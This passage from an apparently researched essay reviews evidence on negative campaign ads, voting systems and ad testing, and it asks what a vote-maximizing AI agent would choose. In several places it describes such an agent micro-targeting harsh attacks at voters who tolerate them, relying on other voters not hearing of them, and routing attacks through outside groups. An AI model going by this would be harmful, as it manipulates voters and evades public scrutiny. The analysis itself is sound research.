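This argument is weaker because many of the studies behind it didn't assign attacks at random, and campaigns in trouble tend to attack more. *Reexamining the Effects of Electoral Competition on Negative Advertising* examined 374 US campaigns for senator and governor from 2000 through 2018 and found that incumbents of both parties became more negative as their races became more competitive. An incumbent who attacks a lot and then wins narrowly may have needed the attacks to win.

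The same doubt applies to *Negative Advertising and the Dynamics of Candidate Support*, which followed 80 races for governor and senator through their last 12 weeks. A candidate's support slowly fell as their ads became more negative than the opponent's. Attacks may have caused the fall, or candidates whose support was already slipping may have turned to attacks.

Comparing candidates who had the same poll numbers would help with this problem, but it can also hide some of the effect of attacks. Suppose a candidate's attacks in September add 3 points to their poll numbers by October. If a researcher compares that candidate only with others who had the same poll numbers in October, the estimated effect of the attacks will leave out those 3 points. *Hostile Campaign Rhetoric and Electoral Outcomes* controlled for polls from early and midway through the campaign, so its estimate may leave out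 some of the benefit of hostility.

Blackwell, in *Estimating dynamic treatment regimes*, borrowed a method that gives each campaign a weight instead. The weight is 1 divided by the estimated probability that the campaign would choose the tone it did, given its polls and everything else known at the time. If eight of ten trailing candidates attack and two of ten leading candidates do, a trailing candidate who attacks gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and one who stays positive gets 1/0.2, or 5. The eight trailing attackers then count as ten campaigns, and so do the two trailing candidates who stayed positive. Once the leaders are weighted the same way, the attacking and positive groups each contain as many trailing candidates as leading ones, so comparing them is fair. For a campaign lasting several weeks, the weight is 1 divided by the product of the weekly probabilities.

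Blackwell applied this to 68 races for senator and governor in 2000 and 2002. Each additional week of negative advertising added 0.91 points to the Democratic share of the vote, with a standard error of 0.25. The usual method of controlling for polls gave an estimate of only 0.37 points. His later paper, *A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science* (2013), found that attacks helped nonincumbent Democrats and hurt Democratic incumbents.

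This would explain how attacks could work for some candidates and still have an average effect close to zero. It also fits the theory that candidates who are behind have more to gain from attacking, since challengers usually start behind. But the method assumes the researcher has measured everything important that affects both the decision to attack and the result. If campaigns attack when they discover a real scandal, the scandal may have affected the result rather than the decision to go negative. And Lau and colleagues looked for a difference between incumbents and challengers across many studies and didn't find one.

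### No better than positive

Most of these studies test whether attacks work better than positive messages. Attacks could test no better and still be worth running, because each kind of message loses force with repetition. Suppose a campaign's first week of attacks wins 20 votes, the second 12 and the third 8, while successive weeks of positive ads win 15, 8, 5, 3 and 2. In a five-week campaign, it would do best to run three weeks of attacks and two of positive ads, winning 63 votes. A researcher who measured what the last week of each kind added would find 8 votes for both, and might conclude that attacks have no advantage. But if the campaign ran only positive ads, it would win just 33 votes.

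This matters for the 2016 experiments, which tested one more ad on people who had already seen months of campaigning. If the campaigns had divided their money well between attacks and positive ads, one more of either should have had about the same effect, however useful the earlier attacks had been. This argument is weaker against experiments with invented candidates, who have no earlier campaign. Lau and colleagues found no consistent difference between those experiments and studies of real candidates in how attacks affected votes.

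An agent also wouldn't become more positive if attacks worked just as well as other messages. In the earlier example, an agent wrote 200 drafts, 40 of them attacks, and modeled its next round on the 20 that scored best. If tone made no difference to the scores, about 4 of those 20 would be attacks, and the next round would again contain about 40. By luck the number might be 6 or 2, and the next round would then contain about 60 or 20. An agent that only copied its winners would eventually drift to all attacks or none. Since attacks began as a fifth of the drafts, it would end up with only attacks about one time in five.

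So attacks and positive ads winning equally many votes would not be enough to make an agent less negative than human consultants. Either its first drafts must contain fewer attacks than consultants now run, or attacks must lose votes. Backlash could make attacks lose votes, but the British leaflets suggest that mainly personal attacks would provoke it. An agent that learned from voters who react this way might stop mentioning where its opponent went to university but keep criticizing the opponent's record.

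## The case that the voting system decides

Most of the races discussed so far had only two serious candidates, so any vote an attack shifted went to one of the two. A third candidate gives voters who turn against the target or the attacker another option. If enough of them take it, an attack that would help the attacker in a two-candidate race can hurt the attacker in a three-candidate one. On this view, the same agent would attack under some voting systems and hold back under others.

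### Where the lost votes go

Suppose Moss runs an ad that drives away 30 of Hale's voters and, through backlash, 15 of Moss's own. If there is no other candidate and everyone still votes, the 30 go to Moss and the 15 go to Hale, so Moss gains 15 votes overall.

Now there is a third candidate, Pike, who takes no part in the fight. Of the 30 voters who leave Hale, 20 go to Pike and only 10 to Moss. All 15 who leave Moss also go to Pike. The attack has gained Moss 10 votes and lost 15, a net loss of 5, while Pike has gained 35 by staying out of it.

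More generally, if the target loses *T* votes, the attacker loses *B*, and a fraction *s* of the target's lost votes spills over to other candidates, then

change in the attacker's votes = (1 − *s*)*T* − *B*

The attack gains votes only if *s* is less than 1 − *B*/*T*, which is one half in this example. If Hale's former voters split evenly among the remaining candidates, Moss gains 15 votes in a two-candidate race, breaks even with three candidates and loses 5 with four.

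But a candidate can lose votes and still win. If Hale starts with 400 votes, Moss with 380 and Pike with 220, the attack leaves them with 370, 375 and 255, and Moss wins. If they start with 350, 335 and 315, they end with 320, 330 and 350, and Pike wins. An agent rewarded for Moss's vote share would reject the attack in both races. An agent rewarded for Moss's margin over the strongest rival would run it only in the first.

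### Two experiments in Italy

Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, looked for this effect in the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, an Italian town of about 55,000 people. Armando Lamberti, one of the incumbent's two main challengers, agreed to an experiment that randomized what his volunteers told voters in each precinct. They promoted his ideas in 18 of the town's 55 precincts, criticized the incumbent over taxes, waste and debt in another 18, and stayed out of the remaining 19.

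The other challenger did 3.7 points better in the precincts that heard the criticism than in those that heard the positive message. The standard error was 1.8, so the result falls just short of statistical significance. Controlling for the precincts' past votes gives a smaller but more precise estimate of 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Lamberti and the incumbent each lost less than a point, and either loss could easily be due to chance. Together they lost only 1.2 points, so much of the other challenger's gain must have come from somewhere else, such as minor candidates, or from luck.

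Lamberti finished a distant third, so another possible explanation is that voters who turned against the incumbent chose the other challenger because he had a better chance of winning. To remove that motive, Galasso and colleagues ran a second experiment with 2,971 Italians, using actors as candidates in an invented town. None of the candidates belonged to a national party, and in the three-candidate version participants learned that all three had similar chances. One challenger gave either a positive speech or an attack on the incumbent, in a calm or an aggressive tone. The other candidates were always positive.

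| Challenger's speech | Challenger's share, two candidates | Challenger's share, three candidates | Bystander's share | Incumbent's share, three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54% | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| Calm attack | 46% | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| Aggressive attack | 33% | 15% | 54% | 31% |

The attack failed even in the two-candidate race, where no third candidate could benefit from it. Adding a third candidate made the calm attack hurt the challenger more. He lost 15 percent of his support in the two-candidate race and 42 percent in the three-candidate race. But because the attack failed in both, the experiment doesn't show a third candidate turning a good attack into a bad one. Real voters would probably move much less, since the voters in the experiment had no party loyalties and had only just met the candidates. An agent that used this survey as its pretest would have chosen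 the positive speech in both races.

### Fewer attacks in crowded primaries

If spillover matters, campaigns should attack less when they have more opponents. Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, checked this in US primaries for the House, the Senate and governor, because the number of candidates varies more there than in general elections. They counted only candidates with at least 10 percent of the vote. In primaries with two such candidates, 41 percent of the ads criticized an opponent. The figure was 18 percent with three candidates, 17 percent with four and 12 percent with five or more.

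The gap remained when Gandhi and colleagues controlled for other differences between the races, such as how close they were and whether they included an incumbent. They also considered whether candidates in crowded primaries hold back to avoid making many enemies within their own party. If so, the first attack should end that restraint, and campaigns should then respond as they do in two-candidate races. But a rival responded with an attack in 51 percent of the two-candidate primaries and only 21 percent of the three-candidate ones.

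Gandhi and colleagues counted only candidates who won at least 10 percent of the vote. This is a weakness because an attack can push its target below that threshold, which would turn a three-candidate race into a two-candidate race in the data. When they counted everyone on the ballot instead, the gap in negativity between two-candidate races and larger ones shrank from 23 points to 14.5, and four-candidate primaries were almost as negative as two-candidate ones. The finding may be fragile, or campaigns may ignore spillover to candidates who can't win.

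This is evidence about what campaigns do, and campaigns may be wrong about what works. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by consultants' fondness for attack ads alone, since that fondness would presumably be just as strong in a five-candidate race.

### Ranked-choice voting

Under ranked-choice voting, the last-placed candidate drops out and their votes pass to each voter's next choice, until someone has a majority. Candidates therefore have a reason to court their rivals' supporters. If Hale has 400 first choices, Moss 380 and Pike 220, Pike drops out and Moss needs 121 of Pike's 220 voters to win. Kropf (2021) explains in *Using Campaign Communications to Analyze Civility in Ranked Choice Voting Elections* that a candidate who attacks risks offending voters who might have ranked the attacker second.

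But this gives Moss little reason to be polite about Hale. Hale will reach the final round, so nobody will ever count the second choices of Hale's supporters. Ranked-choice voting can even give the attacker the votes that an attack drives from its target to a third candidate. Suppose Pike's 220 supporters would split evenly between the other two, and Moss would lose 490 to 510. Moss runs the attack from the earlier example, which sends 20 of Hale's voters and 15 of Moss's own to Pike. When Pike drops out, the 20 who left Hale pass to Moss and the 15 who left Moss pass to Hale. Moss now wins 505 to 495, a gain of 15 votes, just as in a two-candidate race.

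The outcome depends on Pike's original supporters. If the attack leads 10 of them to rank Hale above Moss instead of below, Moss loses by 495 to 505. A vote-maximizing agent would therefore praise Pike, ask Pike's supporters to rank Moss second, and attack Hale in ways that those supporters wouldn't mind. It would also need to collect people's full rankings in its pretest, because first choices alone would miss most of these changes in ranking.

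New York City's Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025 followed much the same pattern. Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander cross-endorsed, each asking supporters to rank the other second, and both kept attacking Andrew Cuomo, the former governor. A group supporting Cuomo spent millions of dollars on ads against Mamdani. Mamdani led Cuomo by about 44 percent to 36 in first choices, with Lander third at 11 percent, and won the final round by about 56 percent to 44. The alliance may have helped, but Mamdani was already ahead without Lander's voters, and many of them might have ranked him second anyway.

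Candidates also cooperated in San Francisco's first ranked-choice election, in 2004. Rivals held joint fundraisers, according to the Institute for Civility in Government (2014). Denise Munro Robb studied the city's campaign mail and found "team ads" in which candidates asked voters to rank them together. New America's research review *Candidates and Campaigns* reports that Robb found much less negative campaigning overall, but also a few coordinated attacks by these teams.

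Ranked-choice voting doesn't always reward agreeable candidates. FairVote, which promotes the system, points out in *IRV encourages civility and less negative campaigning* that a candidate who is everyone's second choice and hardly anyone's first will be eliminated early. An agent for a minor candidate might need attacks to get enough first choices to survive.

### Is ranked-choice campaigning more civil?

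Todd Donovan, Caroline Tolbert and Kellen Gracey compared voters' impressions of local campaigns in 2013. The survey, which Tolbert (2014) describes in *Experiments in Election Reform*, covered 1,200 likely voters in three cities with ranked-choice voting and 1,200 in similar cities without it. After adjusting for differences between respondents, the chance that someone called the campaign "a lot less negative" than other recent contests was 26 percent in the ranked-choice cities and 14 percent in the others. But voters in the ranked-choice cities were no more likely to remember candidates praising or endorsing each other, which is odd if candidates were courting their rivals' supporters.

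A second survey, in California in 2014, found a smaller difference. FairVote reports that 18 percent of people in the ranked-choice cities and 13 percent in the others thought the campaign was less negative than usual, compared with 42 and 28 percent in the 2013 survey. Both surveys measured what voters noticed, and cities that adopt ranked-choice voting may already have had politer politics.

Kropf studied what candidates wrote in most of the same cities during the same 2013 elections. In tweets by candidates for mayor, negative words made up 0.80 percent of the text in the ranked-choice city and 0.50 percent in the others, and positive words were also less common in the ranked-choice city. Local newspaper articles had more positive words and fewer negative ones under ranked-choice voting, but journalists and letter writers aren't seeking second-choice votes. Counting words is also a crude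 way to find attacks. When Kropf read the tweets, she found candidates in Minneapolis sharing posts from voters who had ranked them alongside their rivals, while in Seattle, which didn't use ranked-choice voting, one finalist never mentioned the other.

The best evidence comes from *Ranked-Choice Voting Reduces Negative Sentiment in Politician Rhetoric* (Huet-Vaughn and Hou, 2026). They collected 1,792 voter-guide statements by candidates for mayor and city council in 59 cities. Some had switched to ranked-choice voting, and the rest were neighboring cities that hadn't. A language model classified each statement as negative or positive. Before the switch, the two groups had followed similar trends, and 7.8 percent of statements were negative in the cities that would later adopt ranked-choice voting. Over the first three elections after the switch, that share fell by 6.4 percentage points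 relative to the neighboring cities, with the largest drop in the first election.

Comparing the same cities before and after the change deals with much of the worry that cities with already polite campaigns are more likely to choose ranked-choice voting. But a negative statement in this study isn't the same as a negative ad. Some of the statements the model scored highest for annoyance complained about property taxes or development without mentioning an opponent. A voter guide is also a mild setting, where every candidate gets the same short space and addresses the whole electorate. A candidate could cut the complaints from a voter guide statement and still pay for attack ads.

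Researchers disagree about how to read some of the other results. New America takes Eamon McGinn's study of mayoral debates as evidence that ranked-choice voting makes them more civil, while Huet-Vaughn and Hou describe the study's results as generally insignificant. There is less sign of civility in national elections. New America reports that Jesse Clark's study of Maine's 2018 congressional elections, the first to use ranked-choice voting, found that outside groups spent more on opposing candidates there. But when he compared Maine's races with the ten most similar districts, the balance of positive and negative spending was about the same.

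Ranked-choice voting probably makes candidates' own messages somewhat more positive in local elections. There is little reason to expect it to change the behavior of an agent working for an outside group in a close race between a Democrat and a Republican.

### Two-round elections

In a two-round election, the top two candidates go to a runoff if nobody wins a majority in the first round. As with ranked-choice voting, the finalists need votes from supporters of eliminated candidates. But in a two-round election, their campaigns have time to change their message between rounds, once they know whose supporters they need.

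The first round also changes which opponent a candidate attacks. In Skaperdas and Grofman's model of a single-round race, nobody attacks the weaker of two opponents. In a two-round election, a candidate in third place may have to do so to reach the runoff. Suppose Hale has 400 votes, Moss 310 and Pike 290, and Pike can run an attack with the same effects as in the earlier example. If Pike attacks Hale, Hale gets 370 votes, Moss 345 and Pike 285, so Pike is eliminated. If Pike attacks Moss instead, Hale gets 435, Moss 280 and Pike 285, so Pike reaches the runoff.

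Pike then has to win 216 of Moss's 280 supporters, or 77 percent, right after attacking their candidate. An agent rewarded for reaching the runoff would still run the attack, while one rewarded for winning the election might look for a way to overtake Moss that Moss's supporters would forgive. The runoff has only two candidates, so there is no spillover, and an agent would have the same reasons to attack as in any two-candidate race.

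The evidence for this is thin. The election in Cava de' Tirreni had two rounds, and the experiment measured only the first, in which the attacker was never close to qualifying for the second. The experiment supports the idea that a first-round attack can help a candidate who is neither the attacker nor the target. Whether campaigns become more negative between rounds, and whether the supporters of eliminated candidates hold a grudge, would need separate tests.

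### Rivals who must govern together

In countries with many parties, a party that wins 25 percent of the vote usually needs partners to govern, so its leaders may avoid insulting a party they hope to negotiate with after the election. An attack on one rival can also help several other parties besides the attacker. Galasso and colleagues cite research by Hansen and Pedersen that finds less negative campaigning in multiparty systems, although a study by Elmelund-Præstekær found that parties in such systems also attack more when they are behind or the competition is fierce.

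In 1996 New Zealand replaced a voting system that favored two large parties with proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. The change produced a multiparty parliament, and Gandhi and colleagues report that Ridout and Walter found more positive campaigns afterward. This comparison stays within one country, but other things also changed in New Zealand over those years. In Germany, where coalitions are normal, most of the candidates who told Maier and colleagues that attacks did more harm than good had attacked anyway.

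Of the two reasons for restraint, only spillover reduces a party's vote, so a vote-maximizing agent that measured votes accurately would take it into account. Coalition negotiations happen after the election, so an agent rewarded only for votes would attack a future partner whenever that gained a few votes, even if the negotiations then failed and its party ended up in opposition. Human party leaders are more careful because they want to govern as well as to win votes.

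Voters might supply some of the missing restraint if they wanted politicians who could work with others. In the Italian survey with three candidates, a calm attack lowered the share of people who expected the challenger to cooperate with neighboring towns from 56 to 47 percent, and the share who thought he would run a successful government from 34 to 19 percent. If those opinions affect votes, an agent would learn to protect its candidate's reputation for cooperation. A party could also give its agent a different goal, such as maximizing its chance of entering government, or forbid attacks on likely partners.

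### Compulsory voting

An attack can help by keeping the opponent's supporters at home, and compulsory voting removes most of that gain. In the earlier formula for the margin, 2*c* + *a* − *b*, the abstention terms *a* and *b* fall to nearly zero if everyone has to vote. The attack that won by 15 votes in the first section would have won by 10 if the 15 people who stayed home had voted for their usual candidates.

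The attack still works in this example, and compulsory voting could even make some attacks more attractive. The attacker who converted 5 voters but kept 12 of their own supporters at home lost by 2 votes. If those 12 had to vote and reluctantly returned to their own candidate, the attacker would win by 10. An agent would drop messages meant to discourage people from voting but might try more boldly to convert them.

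Disgusted supporters might also defect, which would do twice the damage of staying home. Galasso and colleagues' two-candidate experiment in Italy is a small test of this, because participants couldn't abstain. The calm attack reduced the challenger's share from 54 to 46 percent, and every vote he lost went to the incumbent. People with strong party loyalties would be less willing to defect.

Australia has required its citizens to vote in federal elections since the 1920s, and about nine in ten registered voters do. It also uses ranked-choice voting for its House of Representatives. Australian campaigns are still negative, so neither rule is enough to end negative campaigning. In 2016 the Labor Party campaigned on the claim that the government would privatize Medicare, the public health insurance program, and the government denied it. In 2019 Labor's opponents spread a false claim that Labor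 planned an inheritance tax.

These cases show that attacks and misleading claims still occur under both rules, but not how negative Australian campaigns would be without those rules. A better test would be to compare similar elections before and after a place introduced or abolished compulsory voting, and count attacks meant to discourage people from voting separately from attacks meant to change their votes.

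### Attacking only where spillover is small

The spillover argument assumes that an attack reaches everyone, as a television ad does. An agent that writes a separate message for each voter can avoid much of the spillover. In the first three-candidate example, 10 of the voters who left Hale preferred Moss to Pike, and 20 preferred Pike. If the agent could tell the two groups apart, it would show the attack only to voters like the 10 who preferred Moss and send the others a positive message about Moss. Hale would lose 10 votes, all of them to Moss. If the smaller audience also cut the backlash from 15 votes to 5, Moss would gain 5 votes instead of losing 5.

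The agent could also attack both opponents, telling each voter about the faults of whichever one that voter was considering, so that neither opponent would be a bystander. Gandhi and colleagues found no ads that attacked every rival at once when they spot-checked their data. But those were television ads, and a single ad that criticized four people would be hard to follow, whereas separate messages would not be.

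Contrast ads might also help, since they give voters who abandon the target a reason to choose the sponsor. Campaigns in the primaries don't seem to have used them this way. Of the ads that criticized an opponent, about four in ten were purely negative, whether the race had two candidates or three. If consultants had been using contrast ads to limit spillover, that share should have been lower in three-candidate races.

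Selective attacks require the agent to know each voter's second choice, which few voters have told anyone. They also work only if they reach just their intended audience. If a reporter published the ad and the backlash rose back to 15 votes, Moss would lose 5 votes overall, the same as with a television ad. Even with a backlash of only 5, Moss would lose votes overall if more than half of the 10 people the attack turned against Hale chose Pike instead of Moss.

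## Average effects and best messages: what an optimizer would pick

People who expect agents to attack can accept that attacks win no more votes than positive ads on average. The average is what a campaign would expect from an attack picked at random. An agent that writes 50 attacks and tests them all would run only the best one, which can win many more votes than the average attack if their effects vary enough.

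### The best of fifty

Suppose that attacks and positive ads both add 1 point to a candidate's margin on average, but the standard deviation of their effects is 1 point for attacks and 0.5 points for positive ads. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 50 ads lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. The best of 50 positive ads would therefore add about 1 + 2.25 × 0.5 = 2.12 points, and the best of 50 attacks about 1 + 2.25 × 1 = 3.25 points.

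The best attack ad could beat the best positive ad even if attacks were worse on average. If the average attack added nothing, the best of 50 would still add 2.25 points, slightly more than the best positive ad. The worst attacks would also be worse than the worst positive ads, so a consultant who chose ads by instinct would gain nothing from this variety, while an agent that could tell the good attacks from the bad ones would gain a lot.

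The share of attacks would also grow from batch to batch. The earlier agent started with 40 attacks among its 200 drafts and copied the best 20. With accurate scores and the same averages and spreads as above, about 9 of those 20 would be attacks. The next batch would contain about 90 attacks and the one after that about 160, as long as the drafts kept varying as much as before. The agent would end up mostly attacking, even though the average attack was no better than the average positive ad.

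### Lucky winners

Real tests are noisy, so the ad with the highest score has usually been lucky as well as good. If both the true effects and the test errors follow bell curves, the best guess about an ad is

estimated true effect = *μ* + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (score − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average effect of ads of that kind, *τ* is the standard deviation of their true effects and *σ* is the standard error of the test. The fraction in brackets shrinks each score toward the average. It is close to 1 when the test is precise and close to 0 when most of the variation in scores is noise.

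Suppose the agent tests the ads from the first example with a standard error of 2 points.

| Kind of ad | Spread of true effects | Best of 50, perfect test | Winner's score, noisy test | Winner's true effect, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 2.12 | 5.64 | 1.27 |
| Attack | 1.0 | 3.25 | 6.03 | 2.01 |

The winning positive ad appears to add more than 5 points but actually adds little more than the average ad. Noise reduces the best attack's advantage from 1.13 points to 0.74.

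An agent that accounted for this would sometimes prefer an attack with a lower score. A positive ad that scores 6 has an estimated true effect of 1.3 points, while an attack that scores 4 has an estimated true effect of 1.6 points, because a high score for an attack is less likely to be luck. If the effects of attacks vary more than those of positive ads, an agent that accounted for luck would attack more often than one that simply ran the top-scoring ad.

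Testing firms' reports can make the best ads look better than they are. Swayable's *What Persuades Voters* summarizes the firm's experiments on 1,146 ads and other messages in 2020, mostly for Democratic and progressive campaigns. The average effect was about 1 point and the best were above 5, but such scores are weak evidence that any ad had a true effect of 5 points. If every ad had a true effect of exactly 1 point and the standard error was 2, the top 10 percent would still score about 4.5 on average. For the same reason, high scores alone are weak support for the claim in Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that the top 10 percent of ads persuade people regardless of topic. A campaign can check its leading ads by testing them again on new people, since the luck from the first test won't carry over.

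### An archive of campaigns' own tests

Swayable gave its records to academic researchers, who could separate luck from real differences. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed 617 video ads that 51 campaigns had tested in 146 experiments in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 participants each watched either a campaign ad or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving, then said how likely they were to vote for a candidate. Every ad supported a Democrat or criticized a Republican. The archive included every experiment that fit the study's criteria, so campaigns couldn't leave out unsuccessful ads.

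The table shows effects on how likely people were to vote for the candidate, measured on a 100-point scale, with standard errors in parentheses. "Downballot" means races below the presidency.

| Elections | Average effect | Spread of true effects | Contrast ads minus negative ads | Positive ads minus negative ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | +0.6 (1.0) | −1.4 (0.9) |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 (0.4) | +0.2 (0.3) |
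| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.7 (0.2) | +0.3 (0.1) |

The spread in ads' effects is small in absolute terms but averages about half the size of the typical effect, so one ad is often 50 percent more effective than another. The spread is also uncertain; in the 2020 downballot races, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.85 points, so those ads may all have been about equally effective.

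Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate each ad's tone, emotional appeal, speaker, use of facts and other features. No feature consistently predicted an ad's effect on vote choice across all three sets of elections. In 2018, ads that appealed to anger did 3 points better than others, with a standard error of 1. In 2020 the difference was only 0.4 points in downballot races and 0.2 in the presidential race, and either difference could easily be due to chance. An agent that learned from the 2018 results to appeal to anger would therefore have gained little by doing so in 2020.

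The ads' main features together explained between 0 and 39 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the corrected figure in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. People who watched the ads were no better at predicting their effects. Swayable reports that predictions by students trained by political scientists had almost no correlation with the results.

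Ad performance didn't vary consistently with tone either. Positive ads did worst in 2018, though that could be chance, while negative ads did worst in the 2020 presidential race. The campaigns chose the tone of their ads, so these gaps may partly reflect other differences between the ads.

In the presidential results, positive ads beat negative ones by 0.3 points on average. For the best of 50 negative ads to match the best of 50 positive ads, the standard deviation of the negative ads' effects would have to be about 0.13 points larger (0.3 divided by 2.25), which seems quite possible. To match the best of 50 contrast ads, it would have to be about 0.31 points larger than that of contrast ads, a difference nearly as large as the whole standard deviation in that race. An agent working for Joe Biden in 2020 would therefore probably have picked a contrast ad, which still criticizes the opponent.

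### How much testing is worth

Hewitt and colleagues also simulated the effect of ad testing on a typical Senate campaign. They assumed that television advertising costs $200 per vote gained, a new ad costs $15,000 to make and testing costs $2.50 per participant. Testing gained 1,581 extra votes for a campaign with a $1 million media budget and 15,197 for one with $5 million. Without testing, the $5 million campaign would have gained 25,000 votes, so testing raised its total by about 60 percent. The best strategy was to spend about 10 to 13 percent of the budget on making and testing ads.

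An AI agent could reduce the $15,000 to almost nothing, but writing more drafts has diminishing returns. The best of 1,000 ads is about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.25 for the best of 50, and the agent would still have to pay people to watch them all. An agent that can write 1,000 ads wouldn't transform a campaign that already tests 50, unless it also had a cheap and accurate way to test them.

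The simulations assume that an ad that does twice as well as another in a survey would also win twice as many votes, and Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this. They estimate that an ad's effect outside a survey is only about a hundredth as large. If every ad's effect shrank by the same proportion, an agent should still choose the same ad, but some effects may fade faster than others. Suppose an attack scores 3 points and a tenth of its effect lasts until Election Day, while a positive ad scores 2 points and a fifth of its effect lasts. The positive ad would then have an effect of 0.4 points on Election Day and the attack 0.3, but an agent that measured reactions right after viewing would run the attack.

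### Do attacks vary more?

The example assumed that attacks vary twice as much as positive ads. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the spread for each set of elections but not for each tone, so their results don't show whether this is true.

There are reasons to expect the effects of attacks to vary more than those of positive ads. An opponent's faults can be anything from a criminal conviction to an unpopular vote on parking, while many positive ads make similar promises. Some attacks may also provoke a backlash while others don't. Strategists tend to see attacks as the riskier choice.

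But an agent can choose only among its own opponent's faults. If attacks vary in effect mainly because some opponents are scandalous and others are dull, an agent facing a dull one can't use that variation unless it invents a scandal. It can use only the variation within its own race. For ads of all kinds, most of the variation does seem to be within races. When Hewitt and colleagues compared only ads from the same experiment, the spread fell from 1.4 to 1.3 points in 2018 and from 0.5 to 0.4 in the 2020 downballot races, and hardly changed in the presidential race.

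In the meta-analysis by Lau and colleagues, the five findings with notable gains for the attacker all came from experiments on vote intention, as did the two largest losses. This could mean that some attacks work very well and others fail badly, but small experiments can produce extreme results by chance. The findings also compare attacks with other messages, so an unusually weak positive ad could make an ordinary attack look very effective.

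### Which attacks do well

If some attacks work much better than others, it would help to know what the better ones have in common. Criticism of an opponent's policies seems safer than personal criticism, which was the only kind that caused backlash in the British leaflet experiment. But the policy criticism didn't hurt the incumbent either, and avoiding backlash isn't enough reason for a vote-maximizing agent to use an attack.

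Criticism that is relevant and sounds legitimate tends to lower people's opinion of its target, while strident criticism about something irrelevant tends to lower their opinion of both candidates. So an agent might do well by attacking a mayor's handling of public money and badly by sneering at the mayor's divorce.

The evidence on incivility is mixed. The Polarization Research Lab cites Frimer and Skitka (2018), who found that incivility reduces politicians' approval even among their own supporters. But Motte found that members of Congress briefly gained support after their most toxic days. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, there was no statistically significant difference in performance between ads that called the opponent names and other ads. This evidence gives an agent little reason either to be rude or to avoid it.

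Swayable found that ads mentioning corruption did 0.39 points better than others in the 2020 presidential race. This fits the idea that relevant criticism works, but corruption was one of three issues out of 43 with a statistically significant advantage, and chance would produce about two significant differences. The firm also saw early signs that "clear, sharp critiques of the right" did well. It sells message tests, and this was its own reading of the data, not the academic researchers'.

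Attacks may also work only on some people. According to the Polarization Research Lab, they lower opinions of the target only at certain times and among the small groups of voters who don't mind negativity, and the effect on votes soon fades. The lab takes this as a reason not to attack, but it could lead an agent that chooses who sees each message to attack selectively. Suppose a harsh ad gains 2 points among the 20 percent of voters who tolerate such ads and loses half a point among the other 80 percent. If everyone sees it, the gains and losses cancel, so an experiment that reported only the average effect would show no benefit. But an agent could show the ad only to the tolerant voters and avoid the losses, as long as the others don't hear about it.

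### Letting an outside group attack

Candidates can also avoid some of the backlash if someone else runs the ad. In three experiments, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence*, showed people the same negative ad with different sponsors. Candidates benefited when a party attacked on their behalf, and even more when an independent group did. The Dartmouth's *Study examines attack advertisement funding* (2012) describes a similar result from Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov. Attacks by groups and by candidates were equally persuasive, but candidates suffered more backlash when they ran the attacks themselves.

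Who runs an attack ad could change which ad an agent selects. Suppose Hale loses 6 votes from a harsh ad and 4 from a mild one. If Moss's campaign runs the ads, Moss loses 5 votes to backlash from the harsh ad and 1 from the mild one, so the harsh ad improves Moss's margin by 1 vote and the mild ad by 3. If an outside group runs them, Moss loses only 1 vote from the harsh ad and none from the mild one, so the harsh ad improves the margin by 5 votes and the mild ad by 4. The same agent would therefore choose the mild ad for the campaign and the harsh one for the group.

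In the Senate study by Wang, Lewis and Schweidel, candidates' own negative ads did better than those of political action committees. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments, which changed only the sponsor. Outside groups make different ads from candidates and may air them at different times, so an identical ad could do better under a group's name even if the ads that groups actually make are worse.

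### What an agent would probably pick

An optimizer would probably favor criticism of the opponent's record that voters consider relevant and fair. In a candidate's own campaign, this criticism might often take the form of a contrast ad. Harsh attacks would be more useful to an outside group's agent, or to an agent that could show them only to voters who tolerate them. The favored messages could change from one election to the next, as the results on anger did. An agent that kept testing could adapt faster than a consultant who relies on a favorite formula.

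Whether attacks would crowd out positive ads depends mostly on how much the effects of each kind vary. Researchers could estimate this variation separately for negative, contrast and positive ads using Hewitt and colleagues' data, which are public on Harvard Dataverse, but there might be too few ads of each kind for a precise answer. The data also include only ads that campaigns thought were worth producing, and campaigns may have thrown out the strangest attacks, both good and bad, before testing.

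A more informative experiment would have an AI system write 200 attacks, 200 contrast ads and 200 positive ads for the same candidate in a real race. Researchers would test all 600, then retest the best 10 of each kind on new people, asking them what they thought of both candidates and whether they planned to vote. They would ask again a few weeks later to see which effects had lasted. If the best attacks still came out ahead, an optimizer would have good reason to attack even though the average attack has no advantage. If the best ads of each kind did about equally well, average effects would be a good guide to what an optimizer would find.

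## Whether attacks win by keeping voters at home

An attack can improve the attacker's margin without converting anyone if it keeps enough of the opponent's supporters at home. A pretest that asked people only which candidate they preferred would miss this gain. Research on this effect grew out of a broader worry in the 1990s that negative campaigns were discouraging Americans from voting.

### The five-point estimate

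In *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994) showed people campaign ads with the same sound and pictures but different tones. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Negative Ads Really Hurt?*, 1,655 people took part. The negative ads reduced intention to vote by about 5 percentage points.

The 1992 US Senate elections seemed to confirm this. In *Going Negative*, Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996) sorted the 34 races by tone. Turnout averaged 57 percent of the voting-age population in the positive races, 52.4 percent in the mixed ones and 49.7 percent in the negative ones. After they adjusted for other factors, the gap between positive and negative races was 4.5 points. In the negative races, about 6 percent of people who voted for president skipped the Senate race on their ballot, compared with 3.3 percent in the positive races.

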